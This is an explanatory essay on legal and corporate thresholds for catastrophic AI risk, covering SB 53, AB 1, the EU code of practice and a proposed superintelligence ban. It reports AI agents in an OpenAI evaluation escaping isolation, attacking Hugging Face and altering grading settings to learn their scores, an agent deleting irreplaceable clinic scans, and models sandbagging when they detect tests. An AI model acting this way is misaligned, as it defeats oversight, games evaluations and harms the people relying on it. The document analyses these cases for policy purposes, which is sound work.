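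The fifth condition excludes some accidents that kill many people. Suppose a hospital group lets a frontier model adjust drug doses, and a fault in the model kills 60 patients. The model did not give anyone a weapon or escape anyone's control. A human who made the same mistake would probably not be guilty of murder, which normally requires intent or extreme recklessness. So the risk of this accident is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, although the OECD would class the accident as a serious incident.

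Cyberattacks meet the definition only if the model carries them out without meaningful human oversight. If a gang directs a model step by step through an attack on hospitals, the attack seems to fall outside the definition, no matter how many patients die.

The exclusions remove three further kinds of risk:

- risks from information that the public could find elsewhere in much the same form, without using a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model)
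- risks from lawful activity of the federal government
- harm that a model does in combination with other software, if the model did not materially contribute

The third exclusion repeats the second condition. The first sets a baseline by comparing the model's answer with what textbooks and websites offer, so a developer can't excuse its model by pointing out that a rival's chatbot gives the same answer. This is sensible, since otherwise every developer could cite the others. The baseline is harder to apply when a model assembles scattered public facts into a working procedure, because the procedure may not be available anywhere in a similar form.

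Meeting the definition has fairly mild consequences, because SB 53 does not ban companies from releasing models that pose a catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing such risks and summarise their assessments when they release a model. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, by default every three months. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

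### Thirty incidents or one

Because the definition counts casualties per incident, a larger total can fall below the line while a smaller one crosses it. Suppose that models acting without supervision carry out a series of separate cyberattacks on hospitals:

| What happens | Total | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty incidents with 40 serious injuries each | 1,200 people | No |
| One incident with 51 serious injuries | 51 people | Yes |
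| Thirty incidents with $900 million of damage each | $27 billion | No |
| One incident with 50 deaths and exactly $1 billion of damage | 50 people and $1 billion | No |

In the last case, neither figure exceeds its limit, and the law has no way of adding them together.

One reason to treat a single large event differently is that it can overwhelm local services. Fifty-one badly injured people arriving at one hospital in one night might do so, whereas forty arriving each month in different cities would not. The smaller incidents are no less important, though. If the same fault in the same model causes 30 of them, its developer has had 29 warnings before the last one, and the case for intervening is stronger than after a single unexpected event.

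Much depends on what counts as a single incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. A lawyer could argue that thirty attacks by one model in one weekend are one incident. That argument would have been easier under the July 2025 draft, which referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). Because legislators removed "scheme, or course of conduct", a court might conclude that they did not want the damage from such attacks added together.

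### From 100 people to 50

SB 1047 was Senator Scott Wiener's first attempt to regulate frontier models in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The bill would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm". The main examples of critical harm were mass casualties from weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes that a model committed with little human oversight. The bill gave no number for "mass casualties".

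Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. After the veto, he convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. By September, the version before the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had lowered the number of people to 50. The committee warned that some advocates might not have had time to update their positions on the latest amendments.

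Halving the number made the law stricter, but other changes to the July draft loosened it. The draft covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack, which would have included the case of the gang directing its own attack on hospitals. It also covered conduct with "limited" human intervention, whereas the final law requires that there be no meaningful oversight.

The New York State Senate's text of the original RAISE Act sets the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought the law closer to California's and delayed enforcement to 1 January 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). Under the amended threshold, more than 50 people must die or be seriously injured, or the damage must exceed $1 billion.

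Illinois adopted the same figures in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that it was the first state to make large developers pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that the three states have in effect created a national standard, since developers of frontier models will operate in all of them.

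AI companies' policies have often used much higher figures than the laws. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage as examples of a catastrophe. xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025) was closer to the laws, with more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) described catastrophic outcomes as devastating and potentially irreversible, without giving a number.

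| Law or policy | People | Money | What the threshold is used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Mass casualties | $500 million | Prohibiting a release |
| California, SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Published plans and risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act (as amended 2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Much the same as in California |
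| Illinois (2026) | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | The same, with yearly audits |
| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | Choosing which capabilities to track and guard against |
| Anthropic (2023) | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions | Deciding which safeguards a model needs |
| xAI (2025) | More than 100 dead | More than $1 billion | Safeguards against misuse |

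A death toll of 500 would be ten times Illinois's threshold for a catastrophe but would fall short of OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. OpenAI wouldn't necessarily ignore such an accident, since it has other policies for ordinary harms. But a company whose framework is built around thousands of deaths may not test for ways a model could kill 60 people. A company subject to California's SB 53 has to assess the risks that meet the state's definition, whatever threshold the company prefers.

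None of these texts explains why its number is the right one. The ratio of money to people also varies. A billion dollars divided by 50 people is $20 million a person, while the original New York figures give $10 million. The legislators probably didn't intend an exchange rate, since either kind of damage is enough by itself, but the difference shows how little the pairs of numbers rely on a common method.

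### What a company has to report

"Catastrophic risk" concerns what might happen. SB 53 uses another term, "critical safety incident", for the events that a developer must report to the state's Office of Emergency Services. There are four kinds, and the July 2025 draft defined three of them more broadly:

| Kind of incident | July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or changes or steals them | Always reportable | Only if death or bodily injury results |
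| A catastrophic risk materialises and does harm | Reportable | Reportable |
| A developer loses control of a model | If it causes death, injury or a loss of money or property | Only if it causes death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this | Always reportable | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

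The 50-person threshold doesn't apply to the first and third kinds, where a single injury is enough. In the hospital example, a developer that had lost control of its model would therefore have to report each of the thirty incidents, even though none was a catastrophe by itself.

SB 53 requires a report of stolen model parameters only after someone has been hurt. This is odd, because a thief who copies a frontier model can use it months later, perhaps after removing its safeguards, and a warning would be most useful to the state before anyone is hurt. The EU's code of practice is better on this point because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting such thefts.

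Illinois requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred, whereas California allows 15 days. Both states set a 24-hour limit for imminent danger. California exempts the reports from its public records law, but its Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year, starting in January 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

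In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with a large number of AI agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 then joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them, and to a lesser extent to steal the answers.

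Agents also got into OpenAI's own computers. According to the company, as quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), on 19 July five agents built on the work of others to run commands on its research machines. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved private code for grading the results.

Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) quotes Goli Mahdavi, a lawyer, who called the scale and sophistication of the Hugging Face incident "shocking even by AI safety-research standards". OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). California's lawsuit, filed on 16 November, alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

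The Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) describes it as unclear whether California's frontier AI law required OpenAI to report the break-in to the state, or whether any other incident of the past year met the law's reporting threshold.

The doubt comes from the definitions. The agents had clearly escaped OpenAI's control, but the incident doesn't count as a reportable loss of control because there is no known death or bodily injury. The clause on unauthorised access to parameters doesn't apply for the same reason. There is also no sign of damage close to a billion dollars, the threshold for a catastrophe without casualties.

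The remaining possibility is deception. Agents that use an unauthorised message board are evading a restriction, though a lawyer could argue that this is not the same as deceiving the person who set it. Changing the evaluation's settings looks more like an attempt to subvert controls. The exclusion for evaluations covers only tests designed to elicit "this behavior". OpenAI might invoke it because all this happened in an evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to test hacking skill, not whether agents would deceive the company running it.

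The hardest question is whether the episode showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Hundreds of agents attacked a real company without supervision, and an unsupervised cyberattack is on SB 53's list of dangerous conduct. But agents trying to find out their scores may be no closer to injuring more than 50 people than they were before. The case for a duty to report seems stronger, because the same coordination could do much more damage against a hospital or a power company. Still, a reporting rule is meant to work within days, and the developer's lawyers could spend longer than that disputing whether this one applies.

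The answer would have been simpler under the July 2025 draft, which made loss of control reportable if it damaged anyone's "rights in money or property". The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in would probably have been enough.

OpenAI filed a report under the EU's rules and disclosed a good deal to the public. Bauer-Kahan's office objects that much of what people know about recent losses of control comes from such voluntary disclosures. A company that wanted to stay silent might have had a legal argument for doing so.

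### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises the terms. The government could block a model's release or use only if:

- the risk is foreseeable and imminent
- it involves the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion of damage
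- it comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control

Independent evaluators would check the companies' models and report any imminent risk of this kind to the Department of Commerce within 72 hours. The department would then have to convince a federal judge before it could suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use, and no other federal agency could order a suspension, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). The draft would also override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

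Most of the headlines were about the threshold. Truthdig's *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026) was the bluntest, and TechSpot remarked that killing 49 people and causing $999 million of damage apparently wasn't a problem. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that critics also accused the draft of putting a price on human life.

Mark Neely, a consultant, argues in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (2026) that a threshold for using one power "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable". Police may need strong evidence to search a house, but crimes they can't prove are still illegal. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in even though it wasn't known to have met the threshold of 50 casualties. Anthropic took its thresholds from California's law, where they had been for a year without causing much outrage.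 They are far lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's own 2023 policy.

But SB 53 uses the number to determine which risks a company has to plan for, while Anthropic's draft uses the same number to limit when the government may stop a model. Under the draft, officials with good evidence that a model was about to injure 40 people could not get an order blocking it, and no other federal agency could suspend it. People could sue afterwards, but that would not prevent the injuries. The "free kills" headline is wrong about what the bill would permit, though it points to a real gap in what the government could prevent.

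The word "imminent" may exclude more cases than the numerical threshold does. Suppose a model could guide an amateur through a year of work to make a dangerous virus. Thousands of deaths might be foreseeable on the day of release, but a judge could reasonably say that none was imminent. By the time the danger was imminent, the virus would already exist, and blocking the model would not remove it. Lowering the threshold to one death would not solve this problem if the law kept the word "imminent".

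Many AI safety advocates focused on the procedure and compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Shakeel Hashim, writing in Transformer, judged Anthropic's draft weaker because it sets no standards for the evaluators, who can certify themselves, and because it makes a model much harder to block. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

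These objections are more serious than the one about 49 deaths. An evaluator who depends on the developer for business has a reason not to find an imminent risk, and if nobody reports one, the department may have no case to take to court.

Anthropic defended the draft as "sensible policies" that it had been promoting since June. After the criticism, it told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that part. Stanciuc mentions no promise to change the threshold.

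Neely credits Anthropic with proposing a test that a court can enforce, and also thinks companies that write such proposals tend to set standards they can meet. That suspicion is fair, though this standard came from a state legislature, and Anthropic chose which power to attach it to.

### Assembly Bill 1

On 7 December 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, introduced a bill to rewrite SB 53. The bill would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). Bauer-Kahan argues that models have advanced faster than legislators expected and that the state needs to be much bolder to protect people and critical infrastructure.

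Assembly Bill 1 (AB 1) would change much more than the damage threshold. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. They would also have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. State-assigned evaluators would work inside the largest companies, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders to contain an incident. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, adds that the bill treats recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, as a catastrophic risk in its own right. He strongly supports the bill if legislators fix some technical problems.

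One objection to a threshold of one death or serious injury is that a single death is not a catastrophe in the ordinary sense of the word. Such a threshold would also cover too many models. Suppose people give a popular model 100 million unsupervised tasks a year, and each task has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to conduct on SB 53's list that seriously injures somebody. The expected number of injuries is 10 a year, and if the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one is over 99.99%. Every widely used model of this kind would then pose a "catastrophic risk" every year, and the term would no longer pick out the most dangerous models.

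Supporters can accept this, because they want the threshold to make companies prepare for and report serious harm while it is still small. A threshold that is too low gives a safe company some unnecessary paperwork, whereas with one that is too high, the state may not hear about a problem until the next, larger incident. This is a good argument for a low threshold for plans and reports, but a weaker one for emergency orders, because an official who stops a model on thin evidence can also do harm, for instance to a hospital that relies on it. AB 1 links the orders to critical safety incidents, so when officials can issue them will depend largely on how broadly the final text defines those incidents.

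The lower number alone would not have settled the dispute over Hugging Face, where nobody is known to have been injured. It would have made one argument easier, because an increased risk to one person is much simpler to show than an increased risk to 51. More importantly, AB 1 extends the reporting duty to losses of control like those of the summer of 2026.

Wiener supports amending his own law to require more companies to write safety plans and report incidents. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsors AB 1, said SB 53 may have made Californians "somewhat safer, but certainly not safe". Newsom still describes his veto of SB 1047 as "the right decision at the time", but his administration has now recommended some of its provisions, including baseline safety standards and a way to shut models down.

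The bill can't move forward until the legislature returns in January 2027, and federal legislation may limit its effect. Obernolte and Trahan have also released a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would for three years override state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. Newsweek reports that it could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling AI. Anthropic's draft would override state rules on incident reporting, at least until the company rewrites that part. If Congress passed either draft as written, companies might never have to comply with parts of AB 1, even if California enacted it.

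## How can an AI system be called dangerous before it has done harm?

Thresholds such as 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage describe the result of a catastrophe. To judge a model before its release, regulators and companies look for indicators they can observe earlier and have some reason to connect with later harm. The usual ones are the amount of computing used to train the model, its capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do), and the access people give it, for instance to the internet or a company's files.

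Much of this vocabulary comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023). The paper lists nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception, acquiring weapons and copying itself. It proposes one kind of test for whether a model could do great damage and another for whether it is inclined to. Its rule of thumb is to treat a system as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misused it or that it pursued the wrong goals on its own.

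The rule doesn't depend on how likely either assumption is, so "highly dangerous" describes a worst case and is not a forecast.

### Ten septillion operations

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and its definition begins with capability. Article 3(64) calls capabilities "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk has to meet three conditions:

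1. It is specific to high-impact capabilities.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
3. The impact can spread at scale through the companies that build on the model and their customers.

The first condition, that a risk be specific to the most advanced models, excludes many risks that people would ordinarily call systemic. For example, the whole of society may suffer if pupils stop learning to write because chatbots do their homework. But a company could argue that this risk doesn't meet the condition, because a mediocre chatbot can do homework too.

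"High-impact" is also a relative term. When better models appear, an older one drops out of the top class even though it can still do everything it could before. Suppose an older model could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent. A stronger model makes this guidance less dangerous only if the stronger model would give the same help to anyone who asked. If the stronger model has good safeguards, a poisoner will use the older one.

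Measuring capabilities takes time, so the Act adds a shortcut. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are individual steps of arithmetic. A common estimate for a language model is six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. For a model with 100 billion parameters, that gives:

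- 15 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold
- 20 trillion tokens: 6 × 10¹¹ × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵, above it

Compute is useful as a marker because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, when there is no model to test. Large amounts of compute are also expensive, so the threshold mostly doesn't affect small firms. But the extra five trillion tokens in the example don't make a safe model dangerous, and the compute total doesn't reflect what those tokens contained.

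The threshold also becomes outdated quickly. CSET (2025) listed GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above it. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and is now far behind the most advanced models, so the presumption already covers a model that no longer meets the definition.

The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's 2025 code of practice covers these models. In a statement published with the final text, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They said the compute threshold might have been appropriate when it applied to a handful of models, but estimates suggested that hundreds would exceed it within a few years. They wanted the European Commission to update the threshold, give companies a quick way to contest the presumption, and consider thresholds based on things other than compute, including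 capabilities.

These are reasonable fixes for a threshold that covers too many models. But raising it would mean missing more dangerous ones, because better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations. Training compute also excludes the computing a model uses after training, when it works on a problem for hours or runs as hundreds of copies. The threshold is most defensible as a first filter for deciding whose models to examine more closely, so that not every model in Europe needs testing.

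### Thirty-seven sources of risk

The closer look is the subject of the code of practice. It is voluntary, but regulators will assume that a company following it complies with the corresponding parts of the Act, as CSET explains. Its first appendix lists "systemic risk sources", meaning factors that might give rise to systemic risk alone or in combination with others. They fall into three groups:

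| Group | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Capabilities (14) | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious and persistent infringement of rights; manipulation and deception; working autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning; reasoning about itself, including noticing tests; evading oversight; copying or improving itself; automating AI research; handling text, images and sound; using tools; controlling physical systems |
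| Propensities (10) | Misalignment with people's intentions; misalignment with human values; using capabilities harmfully; making things up; discriminatory bias; unreliability; lawlessness; resisting changes to its goals or seeking power; colluding with other AI systems; conflict or poor coordination with them |
| Affordances and other sources (13) | Access to tools, computing power or physical systems; scalability; release strategy; level of human oversight; ease of removing safeguards; ease of theft; weak security; number of users; balance between attack and defence; vulnerability of the surroundings; lack of explainability; interaction with other AI systems; inappropriate use |

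An affordance is something the model's circumstances allow it to do. The clinic's agent deleted irreplaceable scans because it could operate a file system (a capability), it tended to finish the job by the quickest route (a propensity), and the IT firm had let it delete files without asking (an affordance). If any one of these had been missing, the scans would have survived.

Some capabilities on the list are alarming only in combination with others. A phone app that describes photographs to blind people has the twelfth capability, handling both text and images, but poses no threat. If having any one of the fourteen capabilities made a model dangerous by definition, nearly every chatbot on sale would qualify. The code avoids this by treating the capabilities as things to investigate.

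The code formally applies to models, not to the systems built from them, but the drafters wanted companies to consider the other software a model may become part of and the computing power it may have in use, as far as companies can reasonably foresee them. This was hard to avoid because most of the third group describes a model's surroundings.

Companies that sign must always assess four specified risks:

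- Weapons: the model could enable chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents, for example by making it much easier for a beginner to acquire such a weapon.
- Loss of control: people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- Cyber offence: the model could enable large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
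- Harmful manipulation: it could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

Companies that sign the code also have to look for other risks to health, safety, public security, rights and society. The code's examples include major accidents, public mental health, the concentration of power and "non-human welfare". Signatories therefore have to consider animals when they list risks, which few official texts on AI require.

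The duty is weak, however, because any risk on the final list must still meet the Act's three conditions. The poultry company's use of AI to calculate how many hens it can crowd into a shed would not qualify, because a fairly simple program can do that and the suffering isn't specific to the most advanced models. A stronger candidate would be a model so good at designing farms that it made a new and crueller kind of farming profitable across Europe.

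Six further characteristics help companies to recognise a systemic risk. For instance, the risk may materialise faster than anyone can respond, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate damage. These characteristics resemble the considerations in older accounts of severity, but they only guide judgement, and even a risk with all six is not automatically systemic.

### How a capability triggers safeguards

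To decide when to stop developing or deploying a model, companies choose capability levels in advance and attach safeguards to each. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rated a model's biological and chemical capability "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and "Critical" if, among other things, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. A model rated High needed sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one rated Critical also needed them during development.

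Whether a model can "meaningfully help" depends on what it is compared with, and OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021. A fixed baseline shows the total change across releases. If the company instead compared each new model with the previous one, every change might look small, even though together they could take the models from useless to very dangerous.

The EU's code turns the same method into a procedure. A signatory must describe and justify its risk tiers and outline the safeguards each tier will require. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far. During development, it runs quicker tests at set points, which it may define by time, training compute or the access it has given the model. It then does a full assessment before release, and if the risk is unacceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again.

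Setting the tiers beforehand is the most valuable part of this approach. A company with a finished model and impatient investors will find it easy to persuade itself that the latest result is tolerable, and a written threshold makes that harder. But as CSET notes, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable. Two companies could find the same capability in their models, and one could release its model while the other holds its model back, without either breaking a promise.

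Outsiders will often be unable to check a company's safety assessment. Signatories to the code have to publish summaries of their frameworks and test reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they don't have to publish them at all for models that qualify as similarly safe to an earlier one. A model that was on the market before the code appeared can serve as the standard of safety, provided that the company knows enough about it and some other conditions hold. Years of public use without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than a test, since criminals able to misuse the model may not have tried.

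### Useful skills and bad habits

Most dangerous capabilities are also useful. The ability to find a security flaw in a hospital's software helps both a criminal who wants to break in and a technician who wants to fix it. A model that can explain how viruses infect cells can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. The code takes this into account, giving as an example of good practice measures that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities".

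This is a serious objection to banning capabilities, but a much weaker one to using them as a trigger for safeguards. A developer can keep the biological knowledge in the model, block the most dangerous requests from the public, and give verified researchers wider access. The filter will also wrongly refuse some harmless requests, such as a student's innocent question about toxins. Whether those refusals are justified depends on how much the safeguards reduce the danger, which a capability test alone can't measure.

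Capability differs from propensity too. Imagine two AI agents that could each break into a computer while carrying out some unrelated task:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| How often it tries, per million tasks | 1 | 1,000 |
| How often an attempt succeeds | 90% | 10% |
| Expected break-ins per million tasks | 0.9 | 100 |

Agent A is a much better hacker than agent B, but agent B is the greater concern for anyone running these agents unsupervised. A framework that tests only for skill would wrongly rank agent A as more dangerous.

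The order changes again if a criminal gets hold of the agents. The criminal supplies the intention, so agent A's reluctance to attack anyone unprompted offers little protection, and its skill makes it the more dangerous of the two. Capability is therefore the better guide to misuse, while propensity matters when a system acts on its own. Another reason to give capability more weight in decisions about release is that someone with a copy of a model's parameters can often train away its tendency to refuse while keeping its skills. This is why the EU's list includes the ease of removing safeguards.

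A good assessment covers a system's capabilities, its tendencies, and its affordances, meaning what its environment lets it do. The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed the skill to attack it, a tendency to look for their scores, and a route to the internet. OpenAI could have removed that route without understanding what the agents could do or tended to do.

### What a test can miss

A model that completes a dangerous task in a test is capable of it, but failing the test doesn't prove that a model is incapable. The testers may have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools, or the model may have deliberately performed below its ability.

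The first difficulty is partly one of numbers. Suppose testers ask a model 300 times to carry out one step in making a weapon, and it fails every time. If its true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero. A patient attacker who could make 10,000 attempts at a rate of 0.5% would succeed about 50 times. (This assumes that the attempts are independent, and that the attacker can tell a success from a failure. With weapons, a failure may be expensive or fatal, which is some protection.)

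Test results also depend on how the model is tested. Better instructions, extra tools or further training can bring out skills that a first attempt missed. The European Commission's text calls this work "elicitation" and counts it as part of measuring what a model can do. Under the text's standards for testing, a company can show that its results are accurate by using large samples, keeping test questions out of the training data and rerunning tests under different conditions. The company should also be able to explain how the test environment differs from the real world.

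None of this helps much if the model recognises a test and deliberately does badly. The code's definition of deception includes a model "detecting that it is being evaluated and under-performing". The capabilities to notice tests and to evade oversight therefore differ from the others on the list, because the better a model is at them, the less a test for them can be trusted. A perfect score for harmlessness could come from a model that lacks these capabilities or from one that is extremely good at them.

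Testers can make it harder for a model to conceal dangerous abilities, though these methods don't rule it out. They can check the model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognised the test, or make the test hard to distinguish from ordinary work. They can also compare its results on dangerous tasks with its results on harmless tasks of similar difficulty. A model that writes excellent software but can't find a simple security flaw may be concealing what it can do.

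The other reply is to change what has to be proved, so that developers add safeguards unless they can rule out a danger, as several did over biological weapons in 2025. A missed capability then does less damage. But the safeguards are a burden even when the model turns out to be harmless, and the method works only where there is a safeguard to add. It also offers little guidance on whether to train the next model.

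In practice, testing has often had more basic weaknesses. In 2025, CSET cited reviews which found that fewer than half of the companies examined reported substantive tests for capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism, and that those tests also seemed to lack validity.

### A ban on precursors

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which uses the same markers for a much stronger purpose. The bill, which has not become law, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that the bill defines superintelligent AI as either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

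The wording was broader three weeks earlier, when a summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of domains, and those that developers could easily modify to do so. Many existing models match people at a broad range of tasks, but fewer, if any, outperform them at most tasks, although that depends on which tasks and which people are counted.

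The bill would also immediately pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had made its rules. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to require more tests and paperwork. The chairs warned that hundreds of models would soon reach it, which is a much bigger problem under the bill because work on those models would have to stop.

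Then there are the precursors. The bill bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which it defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them describe most of the six listed traits. They include the capacity to:

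- automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development
- get around restrictions to hack into computers
- help with the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A single trait is enough for a system to be called dangerous. Nobody would be allowed to develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones.

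Del Schlangen objects in Reason that this would outlaw AI that companies are already building. He cites the sponsors' own press release, which describes today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". He also cites an estimate by METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face break-in, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could dispute whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but the bill says "automate *or* greatly accelerate", so it covers a system that automates the work even if the speed-up is modest.

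The objection is right, and the deception trait makes it stronger. Any competent chatbot can write a convincing lie for a character in a novel, and so has the capacity to deceive humans. On a literal reading of the American bill, a university that keeps a copy of an ordinary language model for research could possess a banned system. The EU's code defines deception more carefully, as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others. California's SB 53 is narrower still, because a model must actually have deceived its developer.

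The sponsors would probably accept the first half of this complaint. They want to stop the leading companies from going further, and they think existing systems are already too hard to control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), they point out that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had been doing that July. They also quote the companies' own policies. Meta had said it would "stop development" of a system it couldn't make safe, OpenAI had said it would "halt further development", and Anthropic had said it would pause or delay its models if they outpaced its safeguards. The bill would take that decision away from the companies. Casar told reporters that letting an industry operate by its own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

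There is a good argument for banning superintelligent systems before they exist. If such a system could overpower the people trying to shut it down, a law that applied only once it existed would come too late. The same reasoning justifies bans on possessing the materials for a nuclear weapon, and the bill's sponsors compare its penalties with those for developing one. Some people at AI companies agree with the sponsors. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

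But the argument supports drawing a line early, not this line in particular. Enriched uranium has few everyday uses, and inspectors can measure how enriched it is. The capacity to deceive comes with the ability to write fiction or play poker, and the bill as reported sets no level above which it becomes a precursor. The new department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, but nobody knows how to remove this one and keep a language model useful. Casar also says that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he hopes for "medical breakthroughs", but a ban based on traits this broad would make those harder to achieve.

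Some people who share the sponsors' worries do not support the bill. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". On the day of the announcement, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) wrote in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that a temporary pause, perhaps of several years, might be necessary, but he opposed a permanent and unilateral ban.

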